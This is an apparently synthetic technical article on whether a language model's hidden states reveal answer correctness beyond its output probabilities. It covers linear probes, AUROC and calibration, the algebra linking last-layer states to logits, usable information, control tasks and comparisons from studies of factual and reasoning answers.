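# Correctness signals in a language model's hidden states and in its output probabilities

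## Hidden states, output probabilities and probes

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To do so, it first computes a long series of internal vectors, called its *hidden states*. Since 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers on these vectors and found that the classifiers can often separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The output probabilities can also be used for this, to a degree. Researchers still disagree about how much the hidden states add, both for detecting wrong answers that the model gives a high probability and for learning about a long piece of reasoning while the model is still writing it.

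A *correctness signal* is any measurable quantity that separates correct from incorrect answers better than chance. Even answer length can be one, if a model tends to give longer answers when it is wrong. A correctness signal in the hidden states therefore need not amount to self-knowledge.

### From one token to the next

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called the embedding, in a table. In Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, this vector has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers then modify it one after another. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "is" comes to hold information about France. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. The vector for token $t$ after layer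 $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$. A 32-layer model produces 160,000 hidden states over 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

To choose the next token, the model needs only the last layer's vector at the last position. It rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores $z$ are the *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

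$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how spread out the sampling distribution is. At $\tau = 1$, the model samples from its unaltered distribution; as $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. The program draws a token, say "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each set of logits is a fixed function of one hidden state, so hidden states and output probabilities are not independent sources of evidence.

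### Reasoning traces and how to mark them

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 put it between special markers before the final reply, and one trace often contains several candidate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each chunk and label it right or wrong by comparing it with the known solution. Their classifiers could predict these labels from the hidden states.

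How to mark an answer depends on the task. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, compared strings for trivia questions, checked the final number for school mathematics and ran tests on computer code. String comparison marks "New York City" wrong if the key has "NYC", which is one reason Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a language model to mark answers. Marking errors limit the score that any correctness signal can reach. A correct final answer can also follow from faulty steps, so a label on the answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

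### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a tool for studying what the middle layers of a network do. The model itself stays frozen. For correctness, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions with known solutions.
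2. Save the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer.
3. Label each answer $y = 1$ if it is correct and $y = 0$ if it is not.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the pairs $(h, y)$.
5. Score the fitted probe on questions it has not met.

The logistic regression computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

and training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-y\log\hat{p} - (1-y)\log(1-\hat{p})$ over the training answers. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction an answer lies.

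A probe with 4,096 weights and perhaps a thousand labelled answers can fit chance patterns in its training data, which is why the fifth step matters. Answers to the same question must all fall on the same side of the split, or the probe can score higher by recognising the question. The layer should also be chosen without using the test questions, since choosing it on them would inflate the result. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces factual knowledge from training data to outputs, does this by trying each layer in turn and keeping the one that does best on a separate development set.

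Some researchers replace the logistic regression with a small neural network, which is more flexible. However, Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), explains that nonlinear probes still tend to score well when experimenters assign labels at random, so that only memorising can help. Their high accuracy on real labels may therefore be due more to the probe than to the model. Zhang and colleagues allowed for nonlinear probes, but in many of their settings the best design they found was linear.

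### AUROC and calibration

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of a score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose a model gives three correct answers, with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and two incorrect answers, with scores of 0.70 and 0.30. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer; the exception is 0.55 against 0.70. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

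When the answers come from many questions, a score can have a high AUROC just because it tracks which questions are hard. A *within-question comparison* prevents this. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, compare pairs of answers only within the same question, then average over questions.

AUROC depends on order alone. Halve all five scores above and it stays at 5/6, though the scores now badly understate how often the model is right. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies: of the answers that receive 0.7, about 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the share correct in each:

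$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{mean prediction}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. With all five answers in a single bin, the mean score is 0.66 and the share correct is 0.60, so the error is 0.06. Halving every score lowers the mean to 0.33 and raises the error to 0.27.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rescaled the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to the options of multiple-choice factual questions. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4.1 reduced the calibration error to 0.046, and the AUROC was 0.90. They treat AUROC as unaffected by the rescaling. This is exactly true for questions with two options and nearly true for those with four, where rescaling can occasionally change which of two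 questions has the higher top probability. Overconfident probabilities can therefore still rank answers well, so finding that a model is overconfident does not show that its outputs lack a correctness signal.

### Forms of token confidence

*Token confidence* is any single number taken from the output probabilities. Five forms recur in the literature. For an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens to a question $q$:

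| Measure | Formula | Confident when |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | $\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$ | high |
| Length-normalised log-probability | the sequence log-probability divided by $n$ | high |
| Entropy at token $i$ | $-\sum_v p_i(v) \log p_i(v)$ | low |
| Top-two margin at token $i$ | $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$, the gap between the two largest logits | high |
| P(True) | $P(\text{"True"} \mid q, a)$ | high |

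Sequence log-probability falls with every added token. Kadavath and colleagues avoided it because harder programming problems need longer solutions, which makes length a proxy for difficulty. Dividing by the number of tokens, $n$, corrects for length, but rare words still lower the score. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports that OPT-6.7B, an early open model, assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". A misspelt name also made a true sentence about a basketball player nine orders of magnitude less probable than a false one.

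Entropy and the margin describe a single position, so a study of long answers has to average them across positions or pick one token. They also change with choices of wording that do not affect whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated entropy over whole answers, using 200 samples per question. On programming tasks, the measure got worse as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

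To measure P(True), the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". With a fixed prompt containing six worked examples, Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(True) is in one respect a fairer baseline for probes than sequence probability, because P(True) and a probe on the answer's last token both use the whole answer, while sequence probability scores each token using only the text before it. If a probe beats sequence probability but not P(True), its advantage may come only from access to the finished answer. The comparison with P(True) still favours the probe in another way, because the probe learns from a training set of labelled answers, while the prompt contains few or none.

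### Origins, 2022 and 2023

Alongside P(True), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output, read at the question's last token, to predict the share that would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.864 on held-out trivia and, after training on trivia alone, 0.624 on school mathematics. The training adjusted the whole model and not just a small classifier, so the result does not establish what the original hidden states contained. Because P(IK) depends only on the question, it gives every answer to a question the same score and would be at chance in a within-question comparison. To check whether P(IK) merely measured difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data. A small part of the signal was specific to the model. On questions that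 only the first model got right, mean P(IK) was 0.463 for the first model and 0.409 for the second; on questions that only the second got right, it was 0.408 for the first and 0.477 for the second.

Two further studies left the model's weights unchanged. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents truth, without using labels. Their method completes each question with both "Yes" and "No" and fits a linear probe whose outputs for the two completions, $p^+$ and $p^-$, minimise $[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$. This pushes the outputs to sum to one and discourages both from settling at one half. The probe classified 71.2% of cases correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answer probabilities after balancing and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with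 labels. The method assumes that truth is the most prominent difference between the two completions once normalisation has removed the wording, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) stresses that another difference may be more prominent. Azaria and Mitchell used labels, training a small neural network on the hidden states of true and false statements from five topics and testing it on a sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Comparing the probability of a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 56% with OPT, so the network's advantage was large but measured against a weak baseline. On 245 sentences that OPT had itself generated, the best layer reached only 64% at the standard threshold.

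### Three questions in one

Whether hidden states reveal errors that the output probabilities miss is really three questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

A probe that scores above chance on unseen questions is evidence that the hidden states contain a correctness signal, though difficulty, topic or length may account for some or all of the score.

Under Gekhman and colleagues' strict definition, a correctness signal is absent from a model's outputs only if a score computed from the hidden states ranks answers better than every score computed from the output probabilities. Researchers can't test every such score, so in practice they compare their probe with a handful, and the finding is only as strong as the best score in that handful.

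A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe separately, so its success shows only a correlation between the hidden states and the label. Evidence of use requires an intervention. Kumaran and colleagues made one in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, by adding a "confidence" vector to its hidden states or subtracting it while the model chose between answering and abstaining. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. But they had built the vector only from correct answers, by contrasting those with high output confidence and those with low. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model acts on its confidence, but it doesn't show whether the model also acts on any information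 about its errors that is missing from its output probabilities.

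## What the logits can and cannot leave out

The strict definition of Gekhman and colleagues would require checking every possible output score, which no one can do, but linear algebra answers much of the question of what the logits can leave out at the last layer. The logits at a position are a linear function of the normalised hidden state there, and in many models that state can also be recovered from the logits. So when researchers report a correctness signal in the hidden states that "the logits" lack, they have usually compared the states with a single number taken from the logits or with the logits at another token, or they have probed an earlier layer.

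### From the last hidden state to the logits and back

Let $h$ be the last layer's vector at some position, with $d$ entries, and let the vocabulary have $m$ tokens. The model first normalises $h$. In the common version, RMSNorm, it divides $h$ by the root mean square of its entries. Call the result $s$, and count the learned scale factors that follow as part of the output matrix $W$, which has $m$ rows and $d$ columns. Then

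$$z = W s, \qquad s = \mathrm{norm}(h).$$

In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096 and $m$ is 32,000, so the 32,000 logits can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used this limit to estimate, from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, that the model's hidden states have about 4,096 entries.

Two things are lost on the way to the probabilities. Normalisation removes the length of $h$, since $h$ and $2h$ give the same $s$. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes the normalised states as lying on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, also subtracts the average entry, which removes one more dimension. The softmax then removes any constant shared by all the logits, because adding the same number to each leaves the probabilities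 unchanged.

Someone who has the full set of probabilities at temperature 1 can undo the softmax up to that constant by taking logarithms and subtracting their average:

$$\bar z_v = \log p(v) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_u \log p(u).$$

Let $\bar W$ be $W$ with its average row subtracted from every row, so that $\bar z = \bar W s$. If $\bar W$ has full column rank, meaning that $\bar W x = 0$ only when $x = 0$, the probabilities determine the normalised state exactly:

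$$s = (\bar W^\top \bar W)^{-1}\bar W^\top \bar z.$$

Even if $W$ has full rank, different hidden states can give the same probabilities. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) has rank 2, but the first entry of the state raises all three logits equally. Ignoring normalisation, the states (1, 0) and (5, 0) give the logits (1, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 5), which both become probabilities of one third each. Centring $W$ reveals the problem, because its first column becomes zero and its rank drops to 1.

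Trained models come close to meeting the condition. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected logits from many prompts for six open models and measured how many independent directions they spanned. In five models, the number was within one of the hidden state's width. GPT-2 Small had only 757 directions for a width of 768. They traced this gap to the model using only 757 effective dimensions, so its output layer may lose nothing either. These measurements are of $W$, not $\bar W$, but centring can lower the rank by at most one.

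Recovery needs only $d+1$ suitable log-probabilities (4,097 for Llama 2 7B) rather than the whole vocabulary's, as Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. Their method worked better with a random set of $d+100$ tokens than with the first $d$ in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first $d$ have almost linearly dependent rows in $W$. A user who sees only the five most probable tokens has far less information, as does a researcher who keeps only an entropy.

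### Two states with the same confidence

A model with three tokens and two-entry states illustrates how much a single number can discard. Again ignoring normalisation, let the rows of $W$ be (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| State | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Top-two margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.83 | 1 |

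Suppose that correct answers produce the first state and incorrect answers the second. The top probability, the entropy and the margin are the same for both, so each has an AUROC of 0.5. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) outputs 1 for the correct answers and −1 for the incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 1. Subtracting the third logit from the second gives the same two numbers, so the logits also contain the signal, in the identity of the runner-up token.

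The same holds for any model that meets the rank condition. If $w$ is a probe direction and $u = \bar W(\bar W^\top \bar W)^{-1} w$, then $u \cdot \bar z = w \cdot s$ for every state. Every linear probe on the normalised last state therefore gives exactly the same output as some linear probe on the centred logits. The entries of $u$ sum to zero, so the logit probe measures a contrast between the log-probabilities of some tokens and those of others. For example, if a model tended to follow its wrong answers with "but" and its right ones with a full stop, a contrast between those two tokens would be a correctness signal that the usual confidence measures could miss. Probes fitted to the logits and to the state may still differ, because 32,000 logits and 4,096 state entries are not equally easy to learn from with a few thousand labels. A probe on the unnormalised $h$ can also use the length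 of $h$.

Training need not push everything relevant to correctness into a model's confidence. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains why. When a classifier predicts a label $Y$ from an input $X$ and minimises cross-entropy over all possible functions, its output is the true probability $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, and anyone who knows that output learns nothing more about $Y$ from $X$. A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text, not whether its own answer is correct, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The formal result is weak, however, because Liu, Pan and colleagues prove only that under a mismatched loss there is some distribution of data for which the output omits information about the label. They don't establish whether this happens in real models, or how much.

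### Other positions, earlier layers and the text

The equivalence holds for one position at one layer, and most comparisons in the literature cross positions or layers. For example, a probe on the last token of an answer can use the finished answer, while sequence log-probability uses only logits computed before that token. When the answer is "Paris", the logits at "Paris" are a function of the same state that the probe takes as input, but sequence log-probability doesn't use them. If the probe predicts correctness better, a score that used those logits might still have done as well.

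Probes also often do best on middle layers. Later layers can overwrite what a middle layer holds, or combine it with other information so that no linear probe can recover it from the final layer. So we can't tell from the algebra whether a probe would do better on a middle layer or on the full logits.

Information theory does put a ceiling on what any layer can hold. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and the data processing inequality states that for any function $t$,

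$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

A model's weights are the same for every answer, so the tokens of a text determine the model's hidden states over it. The states as a whole therefore cannot contain any information about correctness that the text lacks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a mathematical problem $X$ with a unique answer $Y$. The question determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero. Likewise, the question and a proposed answer together determine whether the proposal is right.

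Under this ceiling, the vector at a single position can still gain information with depth. The vectors of all positions after layer 10 determine everything in layer 11, so the information in the whole set can only stay level or fall. But attention can move information between positions, as when it brings France into the vector for "is". A probe's score at a fixed token can therefore rise with depth without contradicting the inequality. The last vector can also retain a good deal of information about the preceding text. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, found a surprising amount of it in a single next-token distribution and used it to reconstruct hidden prompts.

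### Information that a probe can use

If the text contains everything, the statement that the hidden states "contain" a correctness signal is true but uninteresting. What matters is how easily a simple predictor can extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. Fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach, and the usable information is how much access to $X$ lowers it:

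$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\bigl[-\log f[X](Y)\bigr], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor gets no input, so the best it can do is predict the base rate. If the family includes every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. When half the answers are correct, predicting the base rate gives a loss of 1 bit. If a logistic regression probe reaches 0.6 bits on unseen answers, about 0.4 bits of information are usable to it.

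Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with an encrypted message. In principle, the ciphertext and a public key determine the plain text, so the encrypted and plain messages have the same mutual information with any label. But a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore increases usable information without increasing mutual information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information.

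A network layer can make information about correctness easier to use. Suppose that in one layer, correct answers give the states (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and incorrect ones give (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. The two entries together determine correctness, but the best logistic regression still outputs 0.5 for every state. If a later layer stores the product of the two entries, a linear probe makes no errors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the first layer's situation as high total information but low usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the later layer's situation as a feature that makes existing information easier to use. The text of a mathematical trace is much like the first layer. A linear classifier on its words will not solve the problem, but the model may already have done some of the necessary computation.

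The definition also lets us ask how much the hidden state adds to a confidence score, which is a better question than whether a probe beats the score. The *conditional* usable information measures this as the fall in loss when a predictor that already has the confidence score also receives the hidden state. A probe might beat the score only because it contains a cleaner copy of similar information, or it might do worse than the score and still add a good deal. Both *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* and *Data Checklist* include this conditional version.

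### Labels on one side of the comparison

The probe also has the advantage of labelled training data, which is separate from anything in the hidden states. To compare internal with external scores, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions, and 1,000 worked nearly as well. A probe may outperform output probabilities because the hidden states contain more information about correctness, or because it learned from the labels what errors look like in that dataset.

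The remedy is to train a classifier on the outputs too. Liu and colleagues scored the same answers with untrained measures, with a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) trained on probabilities and entropies, and with a random forest given hidden activations. The table gives AUROC for MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and TriviaQA (a trivia dataset).

| Dataset and model | Best untrained score | Trained on probabilities and entropies | Trained with hidden activations |
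|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Gemma 7B | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.833 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 7B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.882 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.897 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.874 |

For Gemma on MMLU, labels alone account for 0.034 of the 0.091 gain. Across all twelve model-dataset pairs that Liu and colleagues tested, moving to hidden activations brought more than half of the gain. This is fairly good evidence that labels don't fully explain the gain.

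But the classifier on the output side used only summaries, and richer output features can do much better. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on the 1,000 highest probabilities at each token of an answer, plus the probability and rank of the token the model chose. For Mistral 7B on film-review sentiment, the best untrained score reached an AUROC of 0.62. A trained classifier using only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks reached 0.91, and the full method reached 0.95. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, the figures were 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73. An untrained confidence score can evidently miss much of the information about correctness in the output probabilities.

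Even this method loses information about which token has which probability, because it sorts the probabilities at each position. The two rows of the three-token example are identical after sorting, so the classifier could not tell them apart. Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge this loss as a possible limitation. Neither their main experiments nor those of Liu and colleagues compare a probe on the complete, unsorted logits with a probe on the hidden state that produced them. Based on the algebra, the two probes should perform about equally at the last layer, so the informative test would compare the full logits with earlier layers, using the same labels for both.

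Liu and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B's trivia answers to Gemma 7B and trained a classifier on Gemma's features. It scored 0.925, while a classifier trained on Llama's own activations scored 0.897. Part of what a probe finds may therefore be available to any capable model that reads the text. For Llama 3 8B's answers, however, the classifier using Gemma's features scored lower, at 0.843 compared with 0.874.

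### Control tasks

Using labels also brings back the worry that a flexible probe may learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if a representation preserves its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. As a control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to memorise these labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

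"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, by training them to label each word's part of speech. A linear probe on the first layer had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task may come only from its greater capacity. With the linear probe, the second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4 points).

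The random-label control needs changing for correctness. A probe can memorise random labels for words because the same words recur in training and test data. If every test question is new, a probe can't predict random labels for whole questions, so the control is useless. The labels have to be randomised over something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the position in a reasoning trace. Its probes predict whether copying a state from the trace into another run of the model, known as patching, will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often from early positions than from late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the layers that the study focuses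 on, position alone can't explain the probes' scores, because all 50 probes beat the second control. The average margin was 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Although high selectivity is reassuring, low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe learned the task by itself. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random labels easy to learn, so it can help with the control task too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe, built by prompting the language model itself, that scored 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the paper, although other tests there pointed the opposite way.

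### Log-probability inside the hidden states

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how hidden states and log-probability overlap. They made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. In six open models, they then trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token. The probes did better than the sentence's length-normalised log-probability on three English benchmarks of grammatical judgement, and worse on benchmarks of plausibility, where both sentences in a pair are grammatical but one makes less sense.

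The two scores are only loosely related, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47. Yet a linear regression on the last token's hidden state explained 51% to 68% of the variance in the log-probability, depending on the model. The math does not guarantee this, since a sentence's log-probability includes contributions from all the earlier positions. When Wang and colleagues gave the probe the log-probability as an extra input, its performance did not consistently improve. Measured by conditional usable information, the hidden states added a good deal to the log-probability, which added little to them.

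Grammaticality is different from correctness, since a false answer can be grammatical. The comparison was also unequal, because the probe was trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences and the baseline on none. In Dutch, the result also depended on the form of the test. Across all sentences, the English-trained probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for log-probability. Within pairs of nearly identical sentences, log-probability identified the grammatical one 86% of the time and the probe 84%. Matching the sentences removed differences unrelated to grammar, such as how common their words are, so those differences caused much of the baseline's weakness in the first test.

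## Probes and likelihoods compared on the same answers

Factual questions allow a similar matched test, in which each score ranks many answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues ran this test with about 1,000 answers per question, and their probe ranked the answers better than the model's probabilities did. Later studies have confirmed parts of this result and limited the scope of others, and the probe's advantage depends heavily on which output score it is compared with.

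### Ranking a thousand answers to one question

"Inside-Out" defines knowledge of a fact through ranking. Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers and a set $B$ of wrong answers of the same type, such as other companies or other authors. A score $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to $S$, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

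$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf 1\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\bigr]$$

The full definition also averages over paraphrases of the question, but the experiments use only one wording per question. $K_q$ is the AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as zero. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one and 0 otherwise.

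As an invented example, suppose the question is who designed a certain bridge and the right answer is Ada Lind.

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | yes | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Ada Lind | yes | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Berg | no | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Holm | no | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Of the four pairs, likelihood ranks only "Lind" over "Holm" correctly, so its $K_q$ is 0.25. P(True) ranks every pair correctly except "Ada Lind" against "Berg", so its $K_q$ is 0.75. The probe ranks all four correctly, so its $K_q$ and $K^*$ are both 1. The relative gap between the probe and the best output score is (1 − 0.75)/0.75, or 33%.

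Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. Such answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer (the one it gives by always choosing the most probable token) and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. If the recorded correct answer was missing, as it was for 64% of questions, they added it.

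The output scores were the answer's likelihood, its length-normalised likelihood and P(True). The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state after the question and answer. Its training data came mostly from questions that the model had answered correctly, with each correct answer paired with a wrong one sampled for the same question. The probe therefore couldn't lower its training loss by recognising hard questions.

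In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average $K$ than any output score. The relative gap averaged 40% overall, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output score in every combination, and Llama's gap would have been much larger without it.

One question given to Gemma was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The probe scored the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, P(True) in five, and likelihood in three. Likelihood gave "BMW" by far the highest score, while P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980.

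Gemma also never produced "Volvo Buses" in its 1,000 samples. In 9% of questions across the three models, the probe ranked a correct answer that the model never produced above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% if the answer's likelihood must also be below 0.01.

These added answers put likelihood at a disadvantage, because an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a low likelihood and can hardly rank above the wrong answers that did appear. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage, and the 40% gap is measured against the best output score, so this objection doesn't undermine the main result. The probe still has the advantage of being trained on labelled data. A fairer test would use the same labels to train a classifier on the full logits, both at the answer's last token and where the model is about to write "True" or "False".

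The probe's advantage over likelihood in ranking answers also shrinks when the task is to return one answer. The sampled answer with the highest probe score was correct for 23.7% of questions on average, compared with 22.3% for the answer with the highest likelihood and 21.2% for the greedy answer. If the missing correct answers had been among the candidates, the probe's choice would have been correct for 32.0% of questions.

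### Reading at the answer token

Those answers were bare names, so there was little doubt about where to read the hidden state. A model answering freely might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", and most of those tokens have nothing to do with whether it is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier drawn attention to the *exact answer tokens*, the ones that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct ("Hartford" in this example). They used a language model to find these tokens in each answer.

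Probes trained at many layers and tokens of four models detected a strong correctness signal just after the question. The signal weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again slightly at the end. A natural explanation for the peak is that the state at the answer token, unlike the state at the end of the question, can depend on which answer the model chose.

The table gives AUROC for trivia, for Winobias (a test of gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to) and for mathematics. The "lowest logit" score is the smallest logit among the tokens the model wrote.

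| Score | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: trivia | Llama 3: Winobias | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole answer | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
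| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe on the exact answer scores highest in every column, but its lead depends heavily on the baseline. On trivia with Mistral, it beats the whole-answer logit score by 0.22, but by only 0.10 when the logit score is also restricted to the exact answer. For Llama, the lead with the same restriction is 0.04. Restricting to the exact answer helps both methods, so applying it only to the probe would overstate the hidden states' advantage.

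On Winobias, the probe's lead is above 0.3 for both models, and choosing better tokens does not improve the logit scores. Mistral's P(True) ranks wrong answers slightly above right ones. A classifier trained on the outputs with the probe's labels could at least learn to reverse that score, so this column overstates, by an unknown amount, how much information about correctness the outputs lack.

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. They grouped the questions by how the model usually answered them. When the model was mostly right, the probe helped little. In some groups where the model had no preference for the right answer, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. For one group of questions, Mistral gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but produced the correct answer at least once, and the probe could often find the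 correct one.

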